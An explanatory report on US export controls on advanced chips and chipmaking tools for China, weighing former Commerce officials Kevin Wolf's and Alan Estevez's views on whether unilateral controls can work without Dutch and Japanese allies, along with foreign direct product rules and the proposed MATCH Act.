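# Former US Commerce Officials on Unilateral and Allied Chip Export Controls

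## Who are these former officials, and which rules do they discuss?

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country and who may receive them. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to restrict China's access to advanced computer chips and the machines that make them, often before its allies had similar rules and sometimes against their wishes. Several former officials who led the Commerce Department's export-control work have argued publicly about whether such controls can last without allies. The main ones are Kevin Wolf, who ran export administration under President Obama, and Alan Estevez, who led the department's export-control agency when it issued the first chip rules.

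### The agency and its statute

The agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), writes the Export Administration Regulations, decides licence applications and investigates violations. Its regulations cover commercial goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses; the State Department handles most weapons. A licence is the government's permission for a particular sale, and an exporter's chance of getting one depends heavily on BIS's announced licensing policy. Under a "presumption of denial" an exporter may apply but should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case review" BIS considers each application without presuming either outcome.

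Estevez described BIS as a stretched agency in *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, the transcript of a January 2025 event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He said its budget had been essentially flat since 2010, apart from money for one new office, while its licensing work had at least doubled and its rules had grown from about 30 pages to 250. BIS also doesn't write every rule it issues. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the drafting of its November 2026 chip rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

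BIS takes its authority from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018. The act lets BIS keep a list of controlled items, require licences to ship them, and change the rules without first inviting public comment, as BIS noted in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Wolf (2023), in *Testimony before the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, pointed out that Congress told BIS to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Congress never defined national security for controls that go beyond the traditional concern with weapons of mass destruction and conventional arms. Commercial chips fall largely outside that traditional concern, so each administration has had to decide for itself what national security means when controlling them.

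ECRA does favor controls shared with allies. Wolf (2021), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, quoted the two relevant passages in full. In one, Congress called multilateral controls "most effective". In the other, it found that unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" generally work less well, and that the government should limit them to protecting specific US interests. Two years later, Wolf paraphrased Congress as holding that unilateral controls usually end up ineffective and counterproductive. That is broader than the statute, whose caution applies to goods that foreigners also sell and leaves room for unilateral controls on goods they don't. In late 2022, on the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation podcast *Getting Export Controls Right, With Kevin Wolf*, Wolf said that the United States dominated many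 of the chokepoints in chipmaking.

### Kinds of control

A unilateral control is one that a country imposes alone. A multilateral control is agreed through one of four standing regimes: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (chemical and biological items), the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and dual-use goods). Members agree on a list by consensus, so any member can block a change. Each then writes the list into its own law. A plurilateral control is one that a smaller group of governments adopts outside the regimes, each under its own law. The United States and more than 30 other countries began imposing such controls on Russia in March 2022, and the United States was close to a narrower deal on chipmaking equipment with the Netherlands and Japan when Wolf testified in February 2023.

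Controls also differ in what triggers the licence requirement. Wolf speaks of three "legs".

The first part of the rules is a list in which BIS describes items by their technical characteristics. Anything that fits a description needs a licence for certain destinations. In October 2022 BIS added entry 3A090 for high-performance chips, and it covered Nvidia's A100 and H100.

End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the item. For example, some less advanced chips that could go to China for other purposes need a licence if they are bound for a supercomputer there. Wolf recommends this kind of control when an item is so widely available that listing it would achieve little.

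End-user controls depend on who the buyer is. The main instrument is the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations. Exporters need a licence to supply them, which the agency often refuses. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, is on the list. The list's effectiveness depends on which organisations it names. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium tied to the Chinese government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). BIS did not list Honor, which then resumed partnerships with US firms.

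### Wolf and Estevez

Wolf was Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration from 2010 to 2017. He had previously worked as a compliance lawyer and is now a partner at the law firm Akin Gump and a non-resident fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He left government more than five years before the first of the chip rules, so he has commented on them only as an outsider, though his time in office still influences what he says. On the ITIF podcast he recalled the mantra of the time that export controls "do not pick winners and losers", meaning that officials judged an item by its nature and possible misuse, and did not grant or refuse a licence to help a company's finances.

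Alan Estevez spent 36 years at the Defense Department, much of it in logistics and acquisition, and then worked at the consultancy Deloitte, according to his official Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) biography, *Alan F. Estevez*. He became Under Secretary at BIS in April 2022 and left with the Biden administration in January 2025. He is now at the law firm Covington.

Both men's firms advise companies that these rules affect. Wolf practices export-control law at Akin Gump, and Estevez's firm, Covington, publishes client guidance such as *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Wolf opened his 2021 and 2023 testimony by stating that the views were his own and that he was not arguing for anyone else. At the CSIS event, an audience member asked Estevez, who was then still in office, when it was ethical for former BIS officials to work for companies that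 want weaker controls. Estevez answered that he saw nothing unethical in it, saying that companies talk to government and lawyers earn their living from clients.

It isn't clear which policies these interests favor. US toolmakers lose sales when a control applies to them but not to their Dutch or Japanese competitors, so they stand to gain if allies adopt the same controls, as Wolf recommends. Export lawyers profit from complicated rules whatever the policy behind them; Estevez joked that his rules had paid for some large houses. He later criticized the looser limits on chip sales that chip sellers want.

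Estevez was still in office and defending his own record when he spoke at CSIS on 14 January 2025 (the transcript's heading gives 2024 by mistake), six days before the administration ended. What he said after leaving office needs to be considered separately. Even so, he was modest about his record. On whether the controls would stop China from developing AI models, he said, "The realistic answer is no." He called them a hurdle that would slow China while the United States kept innovating. He also denied that they had hastened China's drive to make its own chips, but he based this on intelligence he could not share, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

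A year later, he was a private lawyer commenting on rules made by others. In a trade-press profile that Covington summarised in January 2026, he warned that selling advanced chips to China would narrow the American lead in AI, because computing power was one of China's main constraints. He said Chinese chipmakers were a couple of generations behind and "not even close", held back by the controls on tools. This was a more confident claim than any he made in office, though his underlying view was the same. He also expected no significant changes to US export controls in 2026, but the rule of November 2026 proved him wrong.

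### The October 2022 rule

For about three decades, the United States had tried to keep a relative lead of a couple of generations over its competitors in important technologies. Wolf explained on the ITIF podcast that this was never a written rule, but it guided licensing. When he was in government, officials drawing up control lists generally started with a weapon, such as a military radar, identified the commercial components that mattered most to it, and set thresholds for those. Much else could be sold, and US exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service.

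On 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told a technology summit that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He wanted the United States to hold "as large of a lead as possible" in the most basic technologies, including cutting-edge processors and memory. If the aim is a relative lead of two generations, an older chip becomes safe to sell each time a new American one comes out, whereas seeking the largest possible lead means keeping the older chip off the market so that the gap widens.

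Three weeks later, on 7 October, BIS put this into regulation with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Exporters now needed a licence to send China the most powerful chips, or computers containing them, and most applications faced a presumption of denial. The rule also covered chipmaking tools, as well as items for Chinese supercomputers and for factories in China that make advanced logic and memory chips. BIS was more lenient with factories owned by companies from the United States or close partner countries, and reviewed their applications for tools case by case. It also tightened controls on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, partly through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment.

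The most unusual part of the new controls required "US persons", which include American citizens and companies, to get a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if the equipment they serviced was foreign-made and outside US control. Earlier controls of this sort generally applied only to those who knew their work would contribute to a weapon. BIS argued that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which removes barriers between civilian and defence industry, had made such knowledge too hard to obtain.

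BIS said it aimed to limit China's military modernisation, including the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and its surveillance of its own citizens. It mentioned artificial intelligence as one tool China could use for both. But in January 2025, Estevez told the CSIS audience that all the chip controls had been about impeding China's ability to build threatening large language models. This explanation partly reflects hindsight because, as he acknowledged, the 2022 rule came out before ChatGPT.

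He also admitted that BIS had got the chip threshold wrong, and that hardly anyone on his team had made a semiconductor. The threshold depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the slower chips to China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS switched to a measure of total processing performance, which covered both chips.

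Wolf said the 2022 rule differed from most earlier export controls in several ways. The United States had imposed it alone. It targeted a single country, while the multilateral regimes' lists don't name any. It had a strategic objective, which was to limit what China's economy could do in these fields. It also reached several steps back in the supply chain, to goods that are essentially commercial. Traditional controls stop at weapons and their parts, but this rule covered the advanced computers that help design military equipment, the chips inside those computers, the machines that make the chips, the components of those machines, and the Americans who service them. In Wolf's reading, the Biden administration had decided that China's ability to make such things at home was itself a threat.

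The text of the rule supports him on the main points. BIS described the new chip control as "unilateral", promised to replace it if one of the multilateral regimes adopted an equivalent, and wrote that Chinese production of these chips would be contrary to US national security. But the rule was not a complete break from past policy. Wolf acknowledged that Washington had occasionally acted alone for strategic reasons, as with commercial satellites, and the first Trump administration had already used US rules against Huawei's foreign suppliers. Estevez credited that administration with starting this approach, but in his view, his BIS moved from controls on particular companies to controls on a whole country.

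### The main chip rules, October 2022 to November 2026

Policy since then has moved in both directions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes a long expansion that came "in fits and starts". The January 2026 rule looks closer to the old goal of a relative lead than to Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead. It opened the way for sales of the H200, which Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes as Nvidia's second-best AI chip.

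- **7 October 2022:** BIS restricts advanced chips, supercomputer items, chipmaking tools and US-person support for China.
- **January 2023:** BIS extends these controls to Macau.
- **October 2023:** BIS resets the chip threshold and, in BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revises the controls on tools.
- **2 December 2024:** BIS widens the foreign direct product rule for tools and chips, controls high-bandwidth memory and adds 140 organisations to the Entity List.
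- **15 January 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, which it disowns in May.
- **16 January 2025:** BIS sets customer checks for chip foundries and packaging firms in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).
- **30 September 2025:** BIS extends end-user controls to affiliates of listed companies, then suspends the change in November; BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.
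- **15 January 2026:** BIS moves H200-class chips for China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, after President Trump announced the policy in December, as BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) notes.
- **19 November 2026:** BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chips for overseas data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

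## How long can US chip controls work if allies do not adopt them?

Wolf told the Senate Banking Committee in February 2023 that a good export control must meet two conditions. It must be "effective", meaning that it stops or hinders the target from getting the item from any source, American or foreign. It must also be "not counterproductive", meaning that a foreign competitor doesn't take the income a US company gives up and use it to out-innovate or even displace that company. Wolf thought unilateral controls usually fail both conditions eventually, because the United States rarely has a monopoly over a commercial technology and can rarely keep one for long. He did not say how many years this takes, and his usual words, "usually" and "eventually", make the claim hard to refute and not much help to an official deciding when to act.

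He presented the test as Congress's view as well as his own, citing section 4811 of ECRA. The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2018) partly supports him. Paragraphs 5 and 6, the passages on multilateral and unilateral controls that he had quoted in 2021 (he transposed the two numbers this time), do not mention income lost to foreign rivals. The nearest support for that is paragraph 3, which ties national security to American companies' competitiveness in global markets and calls for officials to keep checking whether controls are hurting them. Wolf asked Congress to fund a Commerce office to do this checking. Paragraph 4 makes it US policy to seek matching controls from other governments, so an administration that acts alone must still keep seeking them.

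Wolf allowed two exceptions: the United States should act alone to object to human rights abuses and when a problem is urgent, particularly when it threatens American troops. In both cases he thought the control would work better once allies adopted it. The urgency exception could be interpreted broadly. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, Estevez said that AI will drive future military operations and that Washington never wants to put its forces into a fair fight. An official who believes this could defend the October 2022 rule as urgent, and would then disagree with Wolf about how soon the danger arrives.

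### A hypothetical lost sale

Export-control specialists call it backfilling when a foreign supplier makes a sale that a control forbids a US company to make. Suppose an American and a Japanese company make etching machines of about equal quality, and each spends 15% of its revenue on research. A Chinese chipmaker plans to buy 100 machines at $5 million each, half from each company. Each company would take in $250 million and spend $37.5 million of it on research.

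Now the United States bans the sale and Japan doesn't. The chipmaker buys all 100 machines from the Japanese company. That company's research money from the order doubles to $75 million, and the American company gets nothing. The factory opens with every machine the chipmaker wanted, so the control isn't effective. After a few such orders, the Japanese company brings out a better machine than the American one and starts taking customers from its rival in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, which the ban didn't cover. Washington also has less to withhold next time, because Chinese buyers no longer want the American model.

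This result depends on a rival being free to sell. If Japan adopts the same ban, neither company gains on the other. If nobody else makes a comparable machine, the American company loses the whole $500 million, but no competitor gets it, so the control isn't counterproductive in Wolf's sense.

Toolmakers may also make up lost Chinese sales in other countries. Peter Wennink, then chief executive of the Dutch toolmaker ASML, said that if China could not expand, companies would build the factories somewhere else, because someone had to make the chips. His remark appears in *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 investigation by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. If he was right, a control costs toolmakers less than the value of the cancelled Chinese orders.

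### The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023

The main foreign suppliers of chipmaking tools are ASML, which dominates lithography, and Japan's Tokyo Electron, which competes with American companies in several kinds of tool. In February 2023, Clete Willems, a partner at Wolf's law firm, told a House committee that Dutch and Japanese companies had made statements after the October 2022 rule came out suggesting it would help their business in China (WorldECR, *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*). Willems liked much of the rule but thought the administration should have coordinated its release better.

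By then the administration was close to a remedy. President Biden met the Japanese prime minister on 13 January 2023 and the Dutch prime minister on 17 January, and by the end of the month the press was reporting a three-way deal on tools. Wolf believed it was the first time since the Cold War, invasions aside, that allies had joined to control specific items for a specific country outside the standing regimes. The governments had not published the details when he testified, so he was describing what he expected. He thought the deal would leave out four parts of the American rule:

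- services by Dutch and Japanese citizens that help China make advanced chips
- controls on particular buyers, like those under the Entity List
- controls specific to Chinese supercomputers
- controls specific to the production of chipmaking equipment in China

Later that year, both governments issued their own rules, which applied to the whole of China and matched the American controls fairly closely on tools that only advanced chip factories need. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted three of ASML's best immersion lithography machines, and Chinese orders for two of those models fell to zero. Orders for a less advanced model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Chinese factories can use it to make 7-nanometre chips, though less efficiently. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes* notes that Chinese firms buy it for older chips and then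 stockpile it or move it to more advanced production lines.

Wolf's forecast about services proved correct. In October 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP found that no ally had matched American limits on supplying all tools and services to restricted Chinese companies. His forecast about buyers was only partly right, since the Dutch and Japanese had by then restricted the supply of some specified tools to particular customers.

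Estevez, who negotiated with both governments, disputes that the rules were always harsher for American companies. "I think we achieved close to parity," he told The Wire China, though he conceded that US companies were at some disadvantage in places. He cared more about stopping toolmakers from doing major repairs than routine maintenance, which he said the Chinese can do themselves. He also saw value in toolmakers visiting their machines to keep an eye on them.

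The committee's report partly supports that last point, because it would still allow licensed servicing that protects the integrity of a controlled machine. But it also describes chip factories as relying on the toolmakers for maintenance, which is hard to reconcile with Estevez's view that routine servicing matters little. It also isn't clear that the allies stopped major repairs. When the interviewer asked whether Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to do so, Estevez answered, "We put controls on major repairs, yes," and explained that "we" meant the people collectively working on export controls. ASML has a repair centre in Beijing, and most of its exports to China don't need American approval, so it has the means to do large repairs there. This doesn't show that it does them for restricted customers.

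### What the $38 billion counts

According to the committee, Chinese buyers spent $38 billion (often rounded to nearly $40 billion) with the five leading toolmakers in the toolmakers' 2024 financial years. That was 66% more than in 2022 and 39% of the companies' worldwide revenue.

The $38 billion total is a poor measure of backfilling, because three of the five companies (Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research) are American. It also covers services as well as machines, and includes equipment for older chips that most Chinese buyers could purchase without a licence. The House Select Committee on the CCP did not allege that any toolmaker had broken the law, and much of the total was trade that the three governments had chosen to allow. Even if Lam lost some sales to foreign rivals, the committee's percentages imply that its revenue from China rose from about $4.4 billion in 2023 to about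 $6.3 billion in 2024, two years into the controls.

A better measure is sales to Chinese companies that were already on a US restriction list when they bought the tools. In 2024, the three American toolmakers sold them $786 million of equipment, Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML sold them $2.98 billion. From 2022 to 2024, the American total fell by 56%, while the two foreign companies' combined revenue from such customers more than tripled.

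Those trends fit Wolf's argument, but they overstate the backfilling. ASML has no real American competitor in lithography, so a US company couldn't have earned most of its $2.98 billion. Its sales show that restricted companies could still get tools, which counts against the controls' effectiveness, but they are weak evidence of lost American revenue. Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion is closer to an upper limit on the sales to these customers that the American toolmakers lost to foreign competitors that year.

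The growth figure has problems too. Washington kept adding companies to its lists, so a Chinese company could buy the same amount from Tokyo Electron every year and start to count as a restricted customer partway through the period. The memory-chip maker YMTC joined the Entity List in December 2022. The committee also counted companies on a Treasury investment list and a Defense Department list of Chinese military companies, neither of which is itself an export control. The trend may also have reversed since then. Data for early 2025 showed the two foreign companies selling slightly less to restricted customers, and Tokyo Electron's US head said the industry's China sales began to decline that year, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025).

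Lam's sales suggest a gap in US controls that allies could not have closed. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to companies that Washington had already restricted fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies restricted later rose by about $2 billion. The committee suspected that the newer customers were stepping in for the restricted ones. If so, the restricted companies' partners were buying American tools from an American company, and a Dutch or Japanese copy of the Entity List would not have stopped those sales.

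Estevez's "close to parity" is fair for the most advanced tools, which all three governments restrict across China. It isn't fair for restricted customers, because the two foreign toolmakers sold them more than five times as much as the three American ones did, although ASML accounts for most of that difference. Still, the committee found only limited growth in China's advanced logic production since 2020 and attributed this partly to American, Dutch and Japanese rules. Wolf's definition of "effective" includes hindering a buyer, so a control can meet it while toolmakers keep selling billions of dollars of other tools.

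### Controls that expire even with allies

If allies adopt the controls, Chinese companies lose their foreign suppliers, but the controls can't stop a Chinese company from building the same product. Estevez said controls "are good until the Chinese can produce something as good", after which there is no point in keeping them. He expected Beijing to spend heavily on getting around them and to succeed in part.

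The committee's figures from October 2025 fit Estevez's view that China has not caught up in chipmaking equipment. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, but their world share was only 3.2%. A 2015 Chinese roadmap called for domestic immersion lithography machines by 2025 and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced kind, by 2030. By October 2025 China had no commercially viable version of either, although one company had reportedly built a prototype immersion machine.

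Estevez has denied that the controls hastened China's drive to make its own chips. The 2015 roadmap shows that the drive began before the controls, but they may still have sped it up. A factory that can't buy an American tool has a stronger reason to try a Chinese one, and Chinese toolmakers made some of their gains while the controls were in force.

Estevez said that BIS walked through a checklist before imposing a major control:

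1. What is the control trying to achieve?
2. Is it likely to achieve that, "or are we kidding ourselves?"
3. Can BIS enforce it?
4. What will it do to industry?
5. Does it need allies?
6. How is the adversary likely to retaliate?

Only one of the checklist's six questions is about allies, whereas for Wolf allied adoption is the normal way to pass the whole test. The checklist has no question about how long the control will last, even though Estevez calls export controls "a time-based tool". The answer to the second question can go out of date as Chinese companies improve, so BIS would have to keep asking it.

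Estevez's objection to the H200 sales follows from the same reasoning. If a control should last until China can make something as good, allowing the H200 sales gave it up early. He would not have permitted them and said the chip was "multiples better" than the limit his agency had set. After leaving office, he and his former colleagues met at Stanford to review their work on AI, and they thought one of the greatest risks was that President Trump would relax some of the controls. In this case the US government weakened the control, with no foreign competitor involved. Estevez worried less about smuggling because he doubted it could supply chips in the volume China needs.

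Chip companies argue that sales to China keep the country dependent on American technology and pay for research. Estevez called the dependence argument "specious", arguing that China learns a technology and then takes over the market. His reply on research money was weaker, because he quoted his former boss, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, as saying "Democracy is good for business", which doesn't address where the money would come from. Elsewhere in the interview, he accepted part of the companies' point, saying that cutting off revenue from harmless affiliates of listed companies might damage national security.

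### The case for acting first

Gregory Allen of CSIS told a House panel in April 2025 that the Biden administration had pursued multilateral controls aggressively but that the process was slow, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* (2025). In October 2024, the chairman and ranking Democrat of the House select committee had warned the Dutch and Japanese governments that controls lose their effect if they take a year or more to update. At the April hearing, Representative Zoe Lofgren raised the opposite concern that the United States has not achieved much if foreign companies can sell China the equivalent.

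Which of them is right depends on the product. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued that a unilateral security control works when the item gives a military or intelligence advantage that is inherent or not widely available, and that otherwise the control encourages other countries to develop the item (CNAS 2020). AI chips come closer to meeting that condition than most tools do. The committee expected US companies to produce and deploy more than 14 million of them at home in 2025, while estimates of Huawei's output ranged from 200,000 to about 800,000. Most of the American chips were also much faster. China's main alternative was a Chinese company with limited capacity, so there was little risk that allies would replace the chips cut off by an American ban.

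Chipmaking equipment is harder for the United States to control alone. Tokyo Electron can replace some American tools, and the United States has almost no lithography equipment of its own to withhold. China went without EUV machines because the Dutch government, under pressure from the first Trump administration, refused to let ASML sell them. Even the American lead in chips depends partly on other countries. CSIS (2025) lists Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan as controlling chokepoints in the supply chain, and concludes that this limits what the United States can do alone.

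Another argument for speed is that a long negotiation gives Chinese buyers time to stockpile products they expect to lose access to. This argument is strongest for American products, because a sudden US rule can stop those sales at once. A US rule on Dutch machines that the Dutch haven't yet restricted may instead lead buyers to order sooner. China took 26% of the immersion lithography machines that ASML sold in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. That looks like stockpiling, although China's share could also rise because other customers are buying less.

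Among former Commerce officials, Nazak Nikakhtar comes closest to making the case against waiting for allies. She performed the duties of BIS's under secretary in 2019 and was a partner at the law firm Wiley Rein when she testified to a House subcommittee in May 2023. In her *Statement of Hon. Nazak Nikakhtar* (2023), she criticized the idea that US companies should sell technology to China and use the cash to "run faster". She argued that Chinese subsidies far exceed anything those companies could earn from the sales. She also wanted to reverse the export-control reforms of 2009 to 2016, most of which took place while Wolf was in office.

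Nikakhtar's point about subsidies answers the argument that America needs Chinese money to stay ahead of China, but it doesn't address Wolf's concern that a Japanese or Dutch company would collect the money instead. Nikakhtar herself relied on the link between sales and research elsewhere in her testimony, saying that income from older chips pays for developing advanced ones.

She asked for a presumption of denial on sensitive technology for China, but did not argue that Washington should move before its allies. She also wanted closer technological ties with friendly countries, and wanted BIS to require licences for many more of the goods made abroad with American technology and sold to China.

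## When does US control of foreign-made goods reach too far?

Nikakhtar's request for licences on more foreign-made goods would extend extraterritorial controls, which apply US rules to goods made and shipped outside the United States. Such controls give Washington a way to stop backfilling without waiting for an ally. In the earlier etching-machine example, an extraterritorial rule would also forbid the Japanese sale, on the ground that the machines depend on American parts or technology.

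### How US law reaches a foreign machine

Wolf (2024) explained in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that BIS has two ways to control foreign-made goods. One is the de minimis rule, which is based on how much controlled American content a product contains. The seller adds up the value of that content, meaning the parts, software and technology that would need a licence if they went to the same destination on their own, and divides it by the value of the finished product. If the share is above a threshold, the product falls under US export regulations. The general threshold for China has long been 25%, but for some goods it is zero.

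The other is the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which depends on how a company made the product. It can apply to a machine with no American parts if American technology or software went directly into making it, or if the factory used equipment that came from American technology. There are several such rules, and each specifies which goods it covers and which destinations or buyers trigger it.

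When either rule brings a foreign product under US regulations, its maker has to check whether the sale needs a licence, as an American exporter would, but neither rule bans the sale by itself.

Suppose a foreign company sells a Chinese factory a $100 million chipmaking machine that contains $20 million of controlled American parts. The machine also contains chips made with American production equipment.

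| Rule | Test | Under US regulations? | What the maker must replace to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| De minimis, 25% threshold | $20m ÷ $100m = 20% | No | Nothing |
| De minimis, zero threshold | 20% is more than zero | Yes | All $20m of American parts |
| FDPR covering machines that contain such chips | At least one such chip is inside | Yes | The chips, with others made without American technology |

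With $30 million of American parts, the machine would exceed the 25% threshold, but its maker could avoid US control by replacing $5 million of them with foreign parts of the same value. Avoiding control under a zero threshold takes much more redesign. Under the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), the maker may have to find a chip manufacturer that uses no American equipment.

### From 1959 to the tool rule of 2024

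Wolf told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States had regulated foreign-made goods for decades, citing a Federal Register issue from May 1959. For much of that time, the FDPR covered a narrow group of goods that were already on a multilateral control list and came directly from American technology controlled for the same reasons.

During the Obama administration, BIS took over export controls on less sensitive military items and commercial satellites from the State Department, and extended the FDPR to foreign-made versions of them. Wolf ran export administration for most of those years, so he oversaw an expansion of the rule, which he now wants Washington to use sparingly.

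The first Trump administration's August 2020 rule against Huawei was a bigger change. It applied to ordinary commercial goods that no other US control covered, if their makers had used certain American software, technology or equipment. The Biden administration wrote new versions for Russia in March 2022, and for Chinese supercomputers, advanced computing and listed Chinese companies in October 2022. In February 2023 it added one for components of Iranian drones. By Wolf's count, there were then "essentially ten" FDPRs.

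BIS applied the approach to chipmaking tools in December 2024, while Estevez was still running the bureau. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had worked on technology controls at the White House and the State Department, described the reason for the rule to a House subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025). He said American and allied toolmakers had been using a gap in the regulations that let their overseas subsidiaries sell certain equipment to some Chinese factories on the Entity List, although the parent companies could not.

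The new rule covered tools that Washington restricts for all of China, and any tool going to an advanced Chinese factory. A foreign-made tool fell under the rule if it contained any American content (a zero threshold) or anything, such as a chip, made directly with American technology or equipment.

But BIS exempted goods from 33 allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, so the rule didn't cover ASML and Tokyo Electron, the two foreign companies whose sales mattered most. The rule doesn't apply to the $100 million machine if its maker ships it from Japan, but an identical machine from a country that isn't on the list needs a US licence. According to McGuire, the administration exempted the allies because it was still urging them to strengthen their own controls.

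### Can foreign companies design out American technology?

Wolf objected that the FDPR stops working once foreign companies replace the American inputs that bring their goods under it, and that the rule gives them a reason to do so. A toolmaker choosing between an American component and a slightly worse Japanese one now has a legal reason to choose the Japanese one. Wolf accepted that the rule can work "for some number of years" where the United States dominates the key inputs, but he expected it to work only briefly for most foreign goods.

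He refined this in 2024, saying that unilateral controls lose their effect at different rates depending on the technology. He also said that these controls give American companies, as well as their foreign competitors, a reason to develop products abroad without American content.

The FDPR may not work for some products. Wolf asked how the United States could write such a rule for AI software, data sets or algorithms, where it controls no essential input. A chip factory needs specialised machines from a handful of companies, but a programmer in another country can write an algorithm without buying anything American.

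McGuire thinks chipmaking tools are different. Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025) quotes him telling the subcommittee that the controls would be "nearly impossible for any company to design around". In his written testimony, he argued that every chipmaking tool contains an advanced chip, and that nobody can make one without American technology. To escape the controls, a toolmaker would have to remove American technology from the entire chip supply chain, which he said no country except China was trying to do.

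McGuire estimated that a Chinese factory using only domestic equipment could probably make nothing more advanced than a 90-nanometre chip, a type first sold in 2004.

Wolf and McGuire can both be right, because American companies dominate important inputs to chipmaking tools. McGuire's argument also suggests that a very broad FDPR weakens the incentive Wolf worries about. If one chip is enough to bring a machine under US law, the toolmaker gains nothing by replacing the American pump or power supply next to it. Under a 25% threshold, by contrast, every replaced part brings the machine closer to escaping US control. But the broad rule might lead allied governments to see American technology itself as a risk and pay for alternatives. McGuire says they aren't doing this now, but the December 2024 rule exempts most of the governments that could afford to.

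McGuire's own testimony contains some evidence that companies replace American parts when a US rule gives them a strong enough reason. Commerce put most Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List, which cut them off from American subcomponents. They kept buying from allied suppliers, and McGuire said this significantly blunted the American controls. Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers of these parts, and engineers often design tools to accept competing versions from several vendors. But the Chinese toolmakers switched because they could no longer get American parts. ASML and Tokyo Electron would be redesigning their machines to escape US jurisdiction, and they have had much less reason to do that while their home countries are exempt.

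McGuire said the December 2024 rule works, citing slower sales by American toolmakers to restricted Chinese factories in the three months after it came out. The slowdown is consistent with the rule's aim of closing the gap involving overseas subsidiaries. But it is little evidence about whether foreign toolmakers will design out American content, because three months is too short to redesign a machine. The rule also may not fully explain the slowdown, since the House Select Committee on the CCP found a slight dip at the exempt Dutch and Japanese toolmakers too.

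Wolf testified at the same hearing in November 2025. According to Citizen Portal's *Experts tell House panel export-control gaps let China build chipmaking capacity* (2025), a machine-written summary of the session, he urged lawmakers to define "loopholes" precisely and to consider whether a fix would unduly harm American industry. The definition matters because people use the word both for gaps that the drafters probably didn't intend, such as a subsidiary selling what its parent may not, and for trade that another government chose to allow, such as a Dutch sale of an older lithography machine. Stopping the Dutch sale means overruling the Dutch government's choice.

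Medill on the Hill reported that Wolf also asked for more technical experts, Mandarin speakers and people with intelligence experience at BIS. Extraterritorial rules increase that need because BIS has to understand supply chains in countries where it has few staff.

### The MATCH Act

McGuire wanted BIS to suspend the 33 exemptions and restore each country's exemption when it adopted controls fully equivalent to the American ones. A bill in Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would make a similar idea law. In April, Republican congressman Baumgartner (2026) of Washington state set out a detailed version in *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*.

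His text covers two groups of targets. The first is "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning tools and components that China and other "countries of concern" don't make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The list must include everything that already faces a presumption of denial for those countries. It must also include some lithography machines from a category that the United States restricts only for certain Chinese factories, so controls on those machines would extend to all of China.

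The second group consists of facilities in China that make advanced chips, certain Chinese chipmakers already under US restrictions, and every toolmaker headquartered in China. Factories in China that foreign companies already own and run would be exempt.

The procedure runs on a timetable that starts when the bill becomes law:

1. American officials immediately begin asking allied supplier countries to adopt matching controls.
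2. Within 90 days, they review which equipment and factories belong on the lists.
3. By day 120, they report to Congress on the negotiations, including any further incentives that allies might need.
4. By day 240, they either certify that all the allied suppliers have adopted the controls or name those that haven't. The Commerce Secretary can extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days, if allies are taking concrete steps and the State, Defense and Energy secretaries agree.
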